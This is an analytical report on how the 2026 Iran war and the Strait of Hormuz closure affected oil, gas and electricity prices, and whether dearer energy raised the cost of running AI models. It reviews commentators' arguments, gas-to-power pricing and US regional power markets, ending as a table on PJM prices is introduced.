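# The Iran war energy price surge and the cost of AI inference in 2026

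## The war, the fuels it cut off, and what inference is

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to answer a request. It uses electricity, and in 2026 a war disrupted trade in the fuels that many of the world's power plants burn. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within days almost no tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman that connects the Persian Gulf with the open sea. Before the war, the strait carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to a liquid for shipping. By March commentators were arguing that higher energy prices would make AI more expensive to run and strain the companies that sell it. That would happen only if the blocked strait raised the price of power-plant fuels, those fuels raised data centres'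 power bills, and the bills were large enough to matter next to the other costs of an AI answer.

### From the first strikes to December

Some accounts date the closure of the strait to 28 February, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that controls its side of the strait, began warning ships not to pass. Others date it to 4 March, when Iran declared the strait closed and threatened to attack any vessel that tried. The difference hardly matters for fuel supplies, because about ten ships had already come under attack by the end of 3 March and shipowners were staying away. The closure was never total, because Iran made exceptions for countries it considered friendly. It let seven stranded Malaysian ships through on 6 April.

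Also on 4 March, the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure on its LNG contracts, invoking a clause that frees a supplier from its delivery obligations when events outside its control make delivery impossible. Qatar is one of the world's largest LNG exporters, and its cargoes can leave only through Hormuz. On 18 March Iran struck Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar liquefies its gas. The plant was idle, but the strike destroyed about 17 percent of the country's LNG capacity. The strait could reopen in a day if the fighting stopped, but early estimates put full repair of the plant at three to five years. Iranian strikes elsewhere in the Gulf damaged some data centres as well as oil and gas sites.

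On 8 April, Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire that was supposed to reopen the strait. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and from 13 April to 29 May the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports while Iran kept restricting everyone else's traffic. On 17 June, Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran then struck several commercial ships in the strait, and the truce was over by 8 July.

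In the second half of the year, the fighting spread to the routes that Gulf producers had been using to avoid Hormuz. The most important of these is Saudi Arabia's East-West pipeline, which carries crude across the country to the Red Sea port of Yanbu. The September edition of the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put August exports from Yanbu at about half their July level, after attacks on Saudi shipments through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. The United States had by then renewed its blockade of Iran's oil exports. In September attackers hit the pipeline itself. It had been moving more than 5 million barrels a day for export, according to the October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and it stopped completely for a time before partly restarting by 22 September.

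In early December the war continues at a lower intensity, with no settlement in sight. MarineLink's *Oil Heads for Weekly Decline Despite Middle East Supply Threats* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that ending the war did not require a deal with Iran, and that Washington has relied on its blockade and economic pressure. Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, keeps striking Saudi energy sites. Two tankers caught fire after hitting mines in the strait on the night of 1 December, according to Pan (2026), in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*.

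Even so, most of the oil is getting out. AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026) reports preliminary figures from the ship-tracking firm Vortexa that put November loadings of crude and refined products in the Gulf at more than 80 percent of their pre-war level. Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026) cites an Associated Press account of tankers that shuttle through the strait at night with their location systems switched off, then pump their cargo into other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman.

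LNG has recovered much less. Qatar's loadings were only about half of their pre-war level by 10 November, according to gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026). The March strike took out about 17 percent of capacity, so the damage can explain only about a third of the shortfall. The rest is presumably due to the difficulty of getting LNG carriers in and out, and of running a plant without knowing which ships will arrive.

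QatarEnergy has renewed the force majeure repeatedly. In September it extended the suspension of deliveries to some Asian and European buyers into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). On 5 December Saad Al Kaabi, its chief executive and Qatar's energy minister, announced a further extension (Kommersant, *Катар предупредил о продлении ограничений на поставки СПГ*, 2026). He now expects the damaged production lines to restart by mid-2029 (Cabral, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, 2026), which is ahead of the company's schedule but more than three years after the strike.

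### The price of oil

Most reporting on the war's energy cost has followed the price of Brent crude, the North Sea oil that serves as a reference for much of the world's oil trade. Brent has a spot price and a futures price, and the two diverged in 2026. The spot price is what a buyer pays for a physical cargo available more or less now. The futures price, which daily news reports usually give, is what traders agree today for oil in a later month. When oil is short, refiners that need it immediately bid up the spot price, while futures rise less if traders expect the shortage to ease.

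Brent futures rose sharply twice. The price was about $80 a barrel on 2 March, some 10 to 13 percent above its level before the strikes, and reached $118 by 31 March. It then fell as the fighting eased, and on 1 July, two weeks after the memorandum, it was $72, roughly its pre-war level. After the truce collapsed, it rose for four months in a row and ended October at $117.64, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026).

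The second surge in oil prices ended quickly. Brent fell 16 percent in the first week of November, according to MarineLink, and November was oil's first monthly loss since June, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026). The latest price, from early on 4 December, is $93.00, roughly 30 percent higher than before the war.

Spot prices went higher in the autumn. EIA puts the September average at $114, up $23 from August, with a daily high of $131 on 15 September, when the pipeline was out and buyers were scrambling for replacement cargoes. Anadolu Agency's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, a Turkish report on EIA's November outlook, gives an October average of $124, the highest since July 2022 when adjusted for inflation. Front-month futures rose from about $104 to about $118 during October, so accurate spot and futures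 quotes could have differed by $10 or $20.

The spot price jumped in September, even though lost oil production had fallen to its lowest level of the war. Gulf producers had to shut in wells (stop pumping) because they had nowhere to send the oil. EIA estimates that these stoppages peaked at 10.9 million barrels a day in May and fell to 4.8 million by September. According to the agency, the price jumped because the pipeline attacks came after the world had been drawing on its stocks for half a year and diesel had become extremely scarce.

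The disruption also lasted longer than forecasters expected. On 10 March EIA (2026) expected Brent to drop below $80 in the third quarter and end the year at around $70, with an average of $79 for 2026. It warned that this forecast depended heavily on how long the conflict lasted. By October it had raised its forecast for the 2026 average to $96, compared with $69 in 2025. Anything written about AI and energy in March therefore predates the second half of the war.

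### Oil, gas and electricity

Oil, natural gas and electricity trade in separate markets, so the oil price is not a reliable measure of what a data centre pays for energy.

Oil is mostly refined into petrol, diesel and jet fuel for transport. Tankers can take it almost anywhere, so its price is broadly the same around the world. Natural gas heats buildings, supplies factories and fuels power plants. Moving it requires either a pipeline or, by sea, a liquefaction plant, a special ship and a receiving terminal, so its price can differ widely between continents. In 2026 it rose steeply in Europe and Asia but fell in the United States. Electricity can be delivered only where the wires reach, and grid operators have to match supply with demand from moment to moment, so its price varies by region and by the hour.

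Very little electricity comes from oil. In EIA's breakdown of American generation for 2026, natural gas supplies 40 percent, nuclear 18, coal 16, wind 11, solar 8 and hydropower 6. Oil isn't listed separately, so it can be no more than part of the remaining 1 percent, "other energy sources". Oil's share is larger on some islands and in some oil-producing countries, but most big data centres are on grids where it is small. The price of oil, at $131 a barrel, is therefore almost no guide to what a data centre in Virginia or Texas pays for power.

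Gas is the fuel through which the disruption at Hormuz could raise a data centre's electricity bill. The slow recovery of Qatar's LNG therefore affects AI more directly than the price of Brent does, although Brent got most of the headlines.

### What inference is, and who sells it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to generate text. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips, often for months, and adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone uses it.

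A developer can postpone a training run or move it to a place where power is cheap, and its cost does not depend on how many customers the model later attracts. Inference has to happen when the customer asks, and its total cost grows with use. An energy shock that raised the cost of each answer would therefore hurt the companies with the most users most, unless they could pass the cost on.

Companies measure and price AI use in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. Developers usually charge for access to their models per million tokens, with a higher rate for text the model produces than for text the customer sends. Many current models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Those tokens take computing time even if the user never sees them, so a one-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

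Several kinds of company stand between the power plant and the user. An AI lab develops and sells frontier models, the most capable of their day. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main examples here, and both rent much of their computing capacity from others. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) own very large cloud data centres. Google and Meta also build their own models, so the two categories overlap somewhat. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a smaller and newer company that rents out AI chips, often after borrowing heavily to buy them. One question typed into ChatGPT may involve a lab that owns the model, a cloud company that owns the chips, a landlord that owns the building and a utility that supplies the power.

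The question travels over the internet to a data centre, where software splits it into tokens and passes them to a server. The server holds several specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the model's numbers are spread across their memory because one chip can't hold them all. The chips process the whole question more or less at once, then generate the answer one token at a time. They must read through a large part of the model again for each new token, so the operator groups requests from many users and a single reading serves all of them. Nearly all the electricity that enters the chips leaves as heat, which fans or circulating liquid carry away to chillers or cooling towers that also use electricity. The power usually comes from the grid at high voltage, though some sites have their own gas turbines, and transformers step it down for the servers. Batteries cover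 brief interruptions and diesel generators cover longer ones. The generators are normally the only equipment in the data centre that uses oil. American diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon in September, according to the EIA, but the generators ordinarily run only for tests and power cuts.

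## The arguments of March 2026 that dearer energy would strain AI companies

The main arguments about what the war would do to AI companies were made between 10 March and 10 April 2026, weeks before the first company earnings to cover the war. The writers were guessing how long the strait would stay closed, and they disagreed about what the problem was. Some expected higher electricity bills at data centres. Others worried about interest rates, share prices or public opposition, and their arguments hardly depended on whether the data centres themselves paid more for power.

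### The argument in five premises

No one author made the full case that expensive energy would strain a company like OpenAI. Assembled from its parts, the case has five premises:

1. The war raised fuel prices.
2. Higher fuel prices raise the electricity prices that AI data centres pay.
3. Electricity is a large part of the cost of inference.
4. AI companies cannot pass the increase on to their customers.
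5. The companies with the most users and the thinnest margins therefore suffer most.

Higher power prices raise the cost of an AI answer in proportion to electricity's share of that cost. With a hypothetical 50 percent rise in power prices, an answer would cost 25 percent more if electricity made up half its original cost, but only 5 percent more if electricity made up a tenth. A commentator could therefore correctly predict a jump in power prices but overestimate how much it would matter to AI companies.

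Thin margins matter because the same percentage rise in costs removes a larger share of the profit. If costs rise 5 percent and can't be passed on, a company that spends $95 to earn $100 loses $4.75 of its $5 profit, while one that spends $50 loses $2.50 of its $50 profit. The number of users is a weaker guide to the strain on a company, because more users mean a bigger power bill but also bring in more money if they pay. A large user base is a liability only when many users cost more to serve than they bring in.

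### Olson's column and the 900 million users

In *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column published on 25 March, Parmy Olson argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are "more insulated" from the war than the hyperscalers, and that the chip designer Nvidia is perhaps the most exposed of all. She wrote that the daily costs of inference add up, especially for OpenAI, "which claims 900 million weekly users", but that inference puts a much lower and more evenly spread load on energy supplies than training does, and that the labs can delay training. The Week's round-up of commentary, *Could the Iran war pop the AI bubble?*, correctly reported her contrast between labs and hyperscalers.

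Olson argues that investors had treated AI as one business when it was two, a hugely expensive infrastructure business and a cheaper software one. The software side was doing well. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than doubled in three months to $19 billion, and OpenAI's was around $25 billion. Corporate customers were unlikely to cancel their contracts because of a distant war. The labs need data centres but, unlike their owners, are not directly exposed to energy costs.

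Olson put the hyperscalers' building programme at $1.15 trillion and wrote that it relied on cheap, reliable energy, above all natural gas, which supplies about 40 percent of the power for American data centres. Nvidia's position was worse because it earns most of its revenue by selling chips to those same companies. If they build less, it has no cloud subscription revenue to offset the lost sales, as Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) do. Its chips also come from Taiwan, which depends on the Middle East for about a third of its fuel and on Qatar for most of its helium, a gas that chipmakers use for cooling. Olson also cited estimates of $2 trillion in long-term pledges from the Gulf to AI, which now looked precarious.

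Olson's argument about energy has two gaps. The war was raising gas prices mainly in Europe and Asia, and Olson doesn't explain why prices would also rise for the American gas that powers American data centres. Olson also assumes that whoever owns the data centre would bear the extra cost. If a cloud company's contracts let it bill tenants for the power they use, the labs would pay instead. Olson's claim that the labs are not "directly" exposed allows for this, but the column doesn't discuss it.

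Growing demand for inference also makes the comparison with training less reassuring. Jeremy Beaufils, another commentator writing that month, said inference was the main cause of the growth in data centres' electricity use.

### Prices below cost, and prices that swing

Beaufils, who directs a programme on digital disruption at ESSEC Business School, came closest to making the whole argument. His essay, *AI's Energy Problem Was Here Before the War. It Will Stay After* (2026), appeared in his newsletter around 21 March and also in the trade magazine POWER. It starts by claiming that AI prices do not cover costs. Beaufils cites a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026, up from $8 billion to $9 billion the year before, and says that unexpectedly high inference costs were squeezing Anthropic's margins. Investors were paying the difference, much as they once paid for cheap Uber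 rides. Both labs were expected to go public, and their new shareholders would want profits. Beaufils therefore expected AI prices to rise whatever happened in the Gulf, and advised businesses to test their plans against a two- to threefold increase in computing costs.

Beaufils thought energy made this worse, mainly because its price was unpredictable. European wholesale electricity cost roughly €35 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2020 and more than €500 at its peak in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies. He argued that a business can plan around a high but stable price. AI providers have to forecast energy costs years ahead when they set token prices. If those costs swing, a provider must either absorb the swings in its margin or pass them on to customers who have fixed prices of their own. Investors' money was filling the gap in March, and he doubted this could continue once the labs went public.

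The losses are weaker evidence than Beaufils suggests. A company's cash burn includes training, salaries and new capacity, so OpenAI could burn $14 billion and still charge more for each answer than the answer costs to produce. Higher energy prices alone could not easily double or triple the cost of computing. Even if electricity made up half of that cost, its price would have to triple to double the total. His point about volatility is stronger, but it applies only to providers whose power price changes, not to those with long fixed-price contracts.

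Around 22 March, Tej Parikh wrote in his Financial Times newsletter, *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom* (2026), that electricity makes up roughly half of a data centre's operating expenses. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) repeated the figure on 23 March, but it drew on the newsletter, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Operating expenses exclude the purchase of the chips and the building, so electricity's share of the total cost would be smaller.

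Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*, from early April, gave a far smaller estimate, putting electricity at 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a model. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they are shares of different totals, neither of which is the cost of inference.

### The threat through growth and interest rates

Robert Staiger, chief economist of the World Trade Organization (WTO), presented its forecasts on 19 March. He told the Guardian that energy prices staying high all year "could put a crimp on the AI boom". Gizmodo reported the remark under a much stronger headline, *Higher Oil Prices From Trump's Iran War Risk Killing the AI Boom*. Staiger thought AI investment was vulnerable to a weaker world economy because the investment was concentrated in a few very large firms and nobody yet knew how much the technology would deliver. His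 argument did not involve electricity bills.

In the WTO's projections, AI supports the economy as much as it suffers from the war. Staiger, in *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade*, estimates that persistently high oil prices would cut growth in goods trade in 2026 from 1.9 percent to about 1.4 percent. Continued AI spending at the pace of 2025 would add about half a percentage point, enough to offset most of the loss. The high-price scenario assumed that oil would average around $90 a barrel for the year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WTO warns Middle East war could hit global trade* (2026). EIA's October forecast was higher, so the WTO's scenario assumed too low an oil price.

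Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, a financial data service, was more worried about the stock market. Before the war, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had planned to spend about $635 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with $383 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2019. Otto told Reuters that persistently high oil prices could force the companies to revise those plans in the first half of the year, which could set off a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets". The Reuters report of 31 March, *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test* (Swift, 2026), adds that none of the companies had yet signalled a cut. Otto had suggested the day before, in the research note *CERAWeek 2026* (Otto, 2026), that they might push some of the spending into 2027 and 2028.

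The $635 billion pays for buildings and equipment, so higher electricity prices would not by themselves increase it. Otto's argument holds only if expensive energy hurts consumers and companies generally and the hyperscalers become less willing to spend as a result. Oil prices are a reasonable indicator of that wider harm.

The Information's *What the Iran War Means for the Funding of AI* (2026), written in the second week of the war, argued that the danger was high borrowing costs. Expensive oil would raise inflation, which would keep interest rates up and strain companies that were building with borrowed money. Credit was still available at the time. Amazon sold roughly $50 billion of bonds that same week and had orders for more.

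The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, thought that the share prices of American AI companies were already stretched. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that the war added to the danger because running data centres and making their components both take a lot of energy. The committee gave no estimate of how much costs would rise. It was concerned that nervous investors might sell.

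### Higher household bills and opposition to data centres

Reed Blakemore, director of research and programs at the Atlantic Council's Global Energy Center, accepted much of the energy argument but rejected its conclusion. Calma (2026) interviewed him for The Verge on 10 March in *How the spiraling Iran conflict could affect data centers and electricity costs*. Blakemore expected American LNG exporters to sell more gas abroad, where prices were higher, which would gradually raise gas and electricity prices at home. This would take months, whereas the effect on oil took weeks.

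Even then, Blakemore did not think AI companies would struggle to pay. He called electricity a "relatively marginal" part of the cost of building and operating a data centre. He worried that households would also have to pay more. Many Americans already blamed data centres for their electricity bills, and another increase would give them one more reason to oppose new data centres.

Chatham House's *US energy prices were set to rise long before the Iran war* (2026), published the next day, supports that concern but gives the war a smaller role. American retail electricity prices rose by almost 7 percent in 2025, about twice the rate of inflation. The British think tank blamed ageing grids, federal policies that held back wind and solar power, and rising demand, including from data centres. In its account, AI companies help cause the high electricity prices they pay. On 12 March, Holt Edwards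 of the law firm Bracewell similarly told the Associated Press that the war contributed to electricity prices but was probably not the driver.

The Trump administration's partial answer to public anger was a pledge by technology companies to pay for the energy their data centres need. Chatham House pointed out that the pledge was voluntary and had no federal oversight, and that a company that builds its own power plant still competes with everyone else for fuel and equipment.

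### The case that American data centres were safe

The commentators disagreed most clearly about American gas. Parikh and Blakemore both expected exporters to seek higher prices abroad, which would raise prices at home. Chatham House saw a muted reaction, because limits on export capacity kept the American market largely separate. But it expected the war to push exports to their maximum, and thought a long conflict might encourage companies to build more terminals. So the two sides were partly talking about different periods. Full terminals can keep American gas cheap until new ones are built, and the price did fall in 2026.

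Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told TIME that most American data centres might see no immediate rise in costs, but that companies could move work to the United States to escape high prices elsewhere, The American Bazaar reports. The American grid already had a very long queue of projects waiting for power, so there might not be enough power for the extra work.

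Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published in the research group's newsletter on 10 April, is the most systematic of these early assessments. The group, which studies the economics of AI and computing, considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months and rated the risk to each part of the industry. It rated the risk as low for data centres in the United States, medium for those in Europe and in Asia outside the Gulf, medium to high for those in the Gulf, and high for investment from Gulf states. It concluded that the war probably would not be "a huge deal" for AI.

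For the United States, the reasoning was that export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid up the price of American gas. For Europe and Asia, Epoch AI separated existing data centres from planned ones. Once a company has bought the chips, power prices would have to rise enormously to make switching them off worthwhile. A planned data centre is easier to abandon, and an energy shock that raised total costs by 10 to 20 percent could end some projects. Even that might not reduce the world's computing capacity by much, because Nvidia could cut its prices, customers could pay more to rent chips, or companies could build in the United States instead.

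The author admitted having no expertise in war, oil or gas, called the specific claims tentative, and excluded dramatic escalation or a severe global downturn. The main assumption held up better than most made that spring, since normal traffic through Hormuz had not returned by December.

Epoch AI's "medium" rating reflects a difference between regions. Palit (2026) warned in *The Iran War*, a brief of 24 March, that the war could raise energy costs for data centres in India and much of Asia, and that burning more coal would make them dirtier. Ang (2026) quoted the computer scientist Bo An of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University in *Asia's AI playbook gets a reality check*. He expected higher power and cooling costs for data centre operators and higher energy and shipping costs for chipmakers. But Bank of America analysts cited in the same Fortune article did not expect the energy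 shock to derail South Korea's AI-led growth that year. That growth came from selling chips, so their forecast is weak evidence of what it would cost to run a data centre there.

All the authors in the table below accepted that the war had raised fuel prices. The table shows where they stood on the remaining premises. A dash means that the author's argument does not address the premise or depend on it.

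| Author | Data centres will pay more for power | Electricity is a large cost | AI companies cannot pass it on | Who suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blakemore, in Calma | Yes, but in the US only after months | No | – | Households, then projects that face local opposition |
| Chatham House | Yes in the US, but mostly for reasons older than the war | – | – | Households |
| Staiger | – | – | – | World trade, and with it AI investment |
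| Beaufils | Yes, especially in Europe | Yes | Not without harming customers | Labs that sell below cost, and businesses that rely on them |
| Parikh, in the Financial Times | Yes, including in the US | Yes | – | Chipmakers, data centres and holders of AI debt |
| Olson | Yes | Yes, for owners | Assumes that owners bear it | Nvidia and the hyperscalers |
| Otto | – | – | – | Hyperscalers' spending plans and the stock market |
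| Epoch AI | No in the US, yes in Europe and Asia | No | Chip renters might pay more | Gulf funding and planned data centres outside the US |

Hardly anyone examined who would end up paying for the dearer energy. Olson assumed that data centre owners would bear the cost, while Beaufils thought it would reach the companies that sell tokens and perhaps their customers. Who is right depends on contracts that neither discussed.

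## How blocked gas shipments change electricity prices, and why the United States differed

By October, gas in Europe and East Asia cost about two and a half times as much as before the war, while American gas had become cheaper. American electricity still became more expensive in 2026, but for reasons other than the war.

### From a gas price to a power price

In most of Europe, much of the United States and parts of Asia, power plants sell their output through a wholesale market. For each hour, or a shorter interval, plant owners offer a quantity of electricity at a price. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. Wind and solar farms usually come first because they burn no fuel. Nuclear plants run almost all the time, and coal and gas plants fill most of what remains. The most expensive plant needed at a given time is called the marginal plant, and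 its offer sets the price that every plant receives.

This rule lets gas affect the price of far more electricity than gas plants produce. Suppose wind and nuclear plants supply 80 percent of the power in one hour and gas plants supply the rest. If the gas plants double their offers, the price of all the power sold in that hour doubles. The wind and nuclear owners earn more, although their costs haven't changed.

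How much a gas plant's costs rise depends on its heat rate, the amount of fuel it burns to produce one MWh of electricity. Gas traders measure heat in million British thermal units (MMBtu), so the calculation is:

fuel cost per MWh = heat rate (MMBtu per MWh) × gas price (dollars per MMBtu)

A fairly efficient gas plant turns roughly half of its fuel's heat into electricity, so it needs about 7 MMBtu of gas per MWh, compared with 3.4 if it wasted no heat. Each extra dollar per MMBtu on the gas price therefore adds about $7 to the cost of a MWh.

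Three benchmarks cover the main gas markets. Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, gives the American price. The Title Transfer Facility (TTF), a Dutch trading hub, gives the European price. The Japan-Korea Marker (JKM) gives the price of LNG delivered to East Asia. The Henry Hub price below comes from Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026), and the others from the EIA's November outlook.

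| Benchmark and period in 2026 | Gas price per MMBtu | Fuel cost per MWh of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Hub, June to August | $2.93 | about $21 |
| TTF, February | $11.27 | about $79 |
| TTF, October | $28.51 | about $200 |
| JKM, February | $10.82 | about $76 |
| JKM, October | $28.59 | about $200 |

European gas already cost much more than American gas before the war. By October, the fuel for a MWh cost nearly ten times as much at the European price as it had at the American price in the summer.

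European news reports usually give the TTF price in euros per MWh, meaning a MWh of heat in the gas rather than a MWh of electricity. EconoTimes' *Dutch TTF Gas Contract Traded Near EUR 100 Early on Nov. 3* (2026) puts the December contract at about €100 per MWh. A plant with a heat rate of 7 burns about 2.05 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, so its fuel would cost about €205 per MWh of electricity.

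The formula gives only the cost of fuel, and the wholesale price can be higher or lower. Gas plants in the European Union and Britain must also pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. A plant with a heat rate of 7 emits about 0.37 tonnes per MWh, so a hypothetical carbon price of €70 a tonne would add €26 per MWh. Less efficient plants have higher heat rates and cost more to run. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) uses a heat rate of 8 for gas plants in the eastern United States, which would give a fuel cost of $228 per MWh at the October TTF price.

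A bigger omission is that gas doesn't set the price in every hour. Suppose it does so half the time, and a cheaper plant sets a price of $40 in the other hours. When the gas plant's cost rises from $79 to $200, the average electricity price doubles from about $60 to $120, while the gas price rises to two and a half times its earlier level. If gas sets the price in only a tenth of hours, the average rises from $44 to $56.

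Expensive gas also changes which plants run, because owners of coal plants can undercut gas plants that they couldn't compete with before. EIA found that power producers in Europe and Asia were switching from gas to coal in the first half of 2026. Switching to coal limits how often gas sets the electricity price, but the extra demand also pushed up the international price of coal. The International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) has a chapter on the switch.

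### Why American gas stayed cheap

If gas could move freely, exporters would buy it for about $3 in Louisiana and sell it for $28 in Rotterdam. This trade would raise the American price and lower the European price until the difference just covered liquefaction and shipping. Parikh and Blakemore expected some of this in March.

Exporters couldn't ship much more gas because, as Epoch AI pointed out in April, American liquefaction plants were already running near their limits. EIA's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026) estimates that the plants exported 17.9 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d) in March, or 94 percent of the maximum that the government had approved. That left room for about 1.1 Bcf/d more, while the closure of the strait had affected more than 10 Bcf/d. EIA's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026) lists the few ways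 to export more: postponing maintenance, starting new plants sooner and using recent increases in the approved limits.

A European or Asian buyer could therefore outbid other foreign buyers for an American cargo but could do little to make a full terminal draw more gas from American pipelines. Whoever had the right to sell the terminal's output received the high price. *US LNG’s nine-figure windfall* (Kennedy, 2026) put the profit at $100 million on every cargo sold in Europe at the end of October, when the TTF price passed €100. That is plausible, because a typical cargo holds about 3.5 million MMBtu, so a price gap of $25 per MMBtu is worth almost $90 million before liquefaction and shipping costs, and the gap was wider that week. Exporters would have shipped more gas at such prices if they could have.

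The gap opened in two stages. By the week ending 24 April, according to EIA, the TTF price was 35 percent higher than before the closure, at $14.80, and the JKM was 51 percent higher, at $16.02, while Henry Hub was 9 percent lower. European prices had fallen since their peak in mid-March. But European gas stores were only 28 percent full at the end of winter, against a five-year average of 41 percent, and European buyers had to compete with Asian ones for cargoes to refill them. In late October, LNG shipments from the Middle East were still about 80 percent below their level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch TTF Gas Contract Rises 6.6% to €93.29 Amid Gulf Disruptions* (2026). Gas prices in Europe and Asia were by then at their highest since December 2022.

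Part of the early price drop at Henry Hub was seasonal, because Americans use less gas when winter ends. But prices were also lower than in the same season a year earlier. The summer average of $2.93 was 6 percent lower than in 2025, Enerdata reports, even though hot weather had raised demand for air conditioning. The price American power plants paid for gas in the second and third quarters was 9 percent lower than a year earlier, according to EIA. EIA forecasts an average of $2.87 at Henry Hub from November to March, 36 percent less than last winter.

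Full export terminals kept the war from raising the American gas price, but the price fell because gas was plentiful. Terminals were also busy in 2022, when Europe was short of Russian gas, yet Henry Hub averaged more than $6. Storage was low that year and producers were slow to respond. EIA estimates that production grew by 5.4 Bcf/d from 2025 to 2026, while LNG exports grew by 2.5 Bcf/d and domestic consumption by only 0.5 Bcf/d. EIA credits rising output from the Permian and Haynesville regions with helping to fill storage over the summer. The Permian is mainly an oil region whose wells also produce gas, so the wartime oil price may have helped make American gas cheaper by encouraging drilling there.

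EIA lowered its price forecasts for American gas as the war continued. In February, before the first strikes, it expected an average of almost $4.40 in 2027. It cut that to $3.59 in April, $3.16 in October and $2.88 in November. Weather and drilling also changed, so these revisions don't isolate the effect of the war, but they suggest that it wasn't making American gas expensive.

### Whether new export terminals will close the gap

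If American gas is cheap because export terminals are full, new terminals should eventually raise its price. In April, EIA expected about 2.4 Bcf/d of new export capacity by the end of the year, roughly a quarter of what the Persian Gulf had lost. The last unit of an expansion at Corpus Christi, Texas, was substantially complete in late August. Golden Pass, a new plant, started in April but exported less than expected for months.

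The government is also letting existing plants export more. It approved increases of 0.5 Bcf/d at Plaquemines in March and 0.1 Bcf/d at Elba Island in April. On 1 December it raised the export limit for another part of the Corpus Christi site by 15.45 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026).

This matters little in the near term because American production is growing faster than exports. EIA expects LNG exports to rise by 1.4 Bcf/d in 2027 and production to rise by 4.6 Bcf/d. The forecast could be wrong, since it assumes a mild winter, and EIA warns that severe cold could cause temporary price spikes. But American gas would have to become about ten times as expensive to match the European price in October.

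The objection is stronger for the 2030s. Oil Change International's *Pay Baby Pay* (2026) projects that American export capacity will more than double by the early 2030s. The group, which campaigns against fossil fuels, calculates that Henry Hub could average about $5.70 between 2026 and 2040, 80 percent more than its 2016 to 2025 average of $3.18. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy that does not campaign against them, also forecasts higher prices. Its *Era of US$2-4/mmbtu Henry Hub natural gas prices ending* (2026) projects that the price will move towards $5 by 2035, adjusted for inflation.

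At $5, the gas for a MWh of electricity would cost $35, compared with $21 in the summer of 2026, a noticeable increase for American data centres. The war is at most a small part of the reason. Both forecasts attribute the rise partly to AI's own demand for power, and Oil Change International adds that producers will have to drill deeper, more expensive wells. New American export terminals would also lower prices in Europe and Asia by sending gas there that would otherwise have supplied the United States. The gap between American and foreign prices would therefore probably close mostly through cheaper gas abroad.

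### American electricity prices in 2026

Americans are paying more for electricity even though their gas became cheaper. EIA expects wholesale prices to average $52 per MWh in 2026 across the 11 trading hubs it follows, 11 percent more than in 2025. It attributes the increase mainly to weather, including Winter Storm Fern in January and a hot summer, especially July.

The average combines regions with very different price changes. EIA expects prices to rise 41 percent in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, and to fall 23 percent in the Northwest. Prices at most other hubs are similar to 2025 prices.

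EIA's July forecasts show some of the reasons. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that the agency expected summer prices in the Northwest to fall from $50 to $27 because of much more hydropower. It expected drops of 30 percent in California and 27 percent in the Southwest, where gas was also cheap. In MISO, the grid for much of the Midwest, it expected prices to fall from $56 to $46 as new solar farms came online. These forecasts predate the worst of the summer heat, so they are probably too low for July. But the October outlook still puts California's price for the year at a historic low of about $25.

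EIA expected power prices to fall in California, the Southwest and the Midwest, which all burn a lot of gas. If the war had raised American power prices through gas, the effect should have appeared there too. Axios' *The energy squeeze behind the Iran war and AI boom* reported in May that the war wasn't directly affecting American electricity, but that prices were rising anyway, partly because of data centres.

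### What raised prices in PJM

PJM matters more to AI than any other American grid because it includes northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Its wholesale costs also rose most. The timing of the rise is the best evidence on whether the war caused it. The table shows the part of the wholesale cost that covers the electricity itself. The figures come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, with those for 2025 taken from a presentation it gave in February (Monitoring Analytics, 2026).

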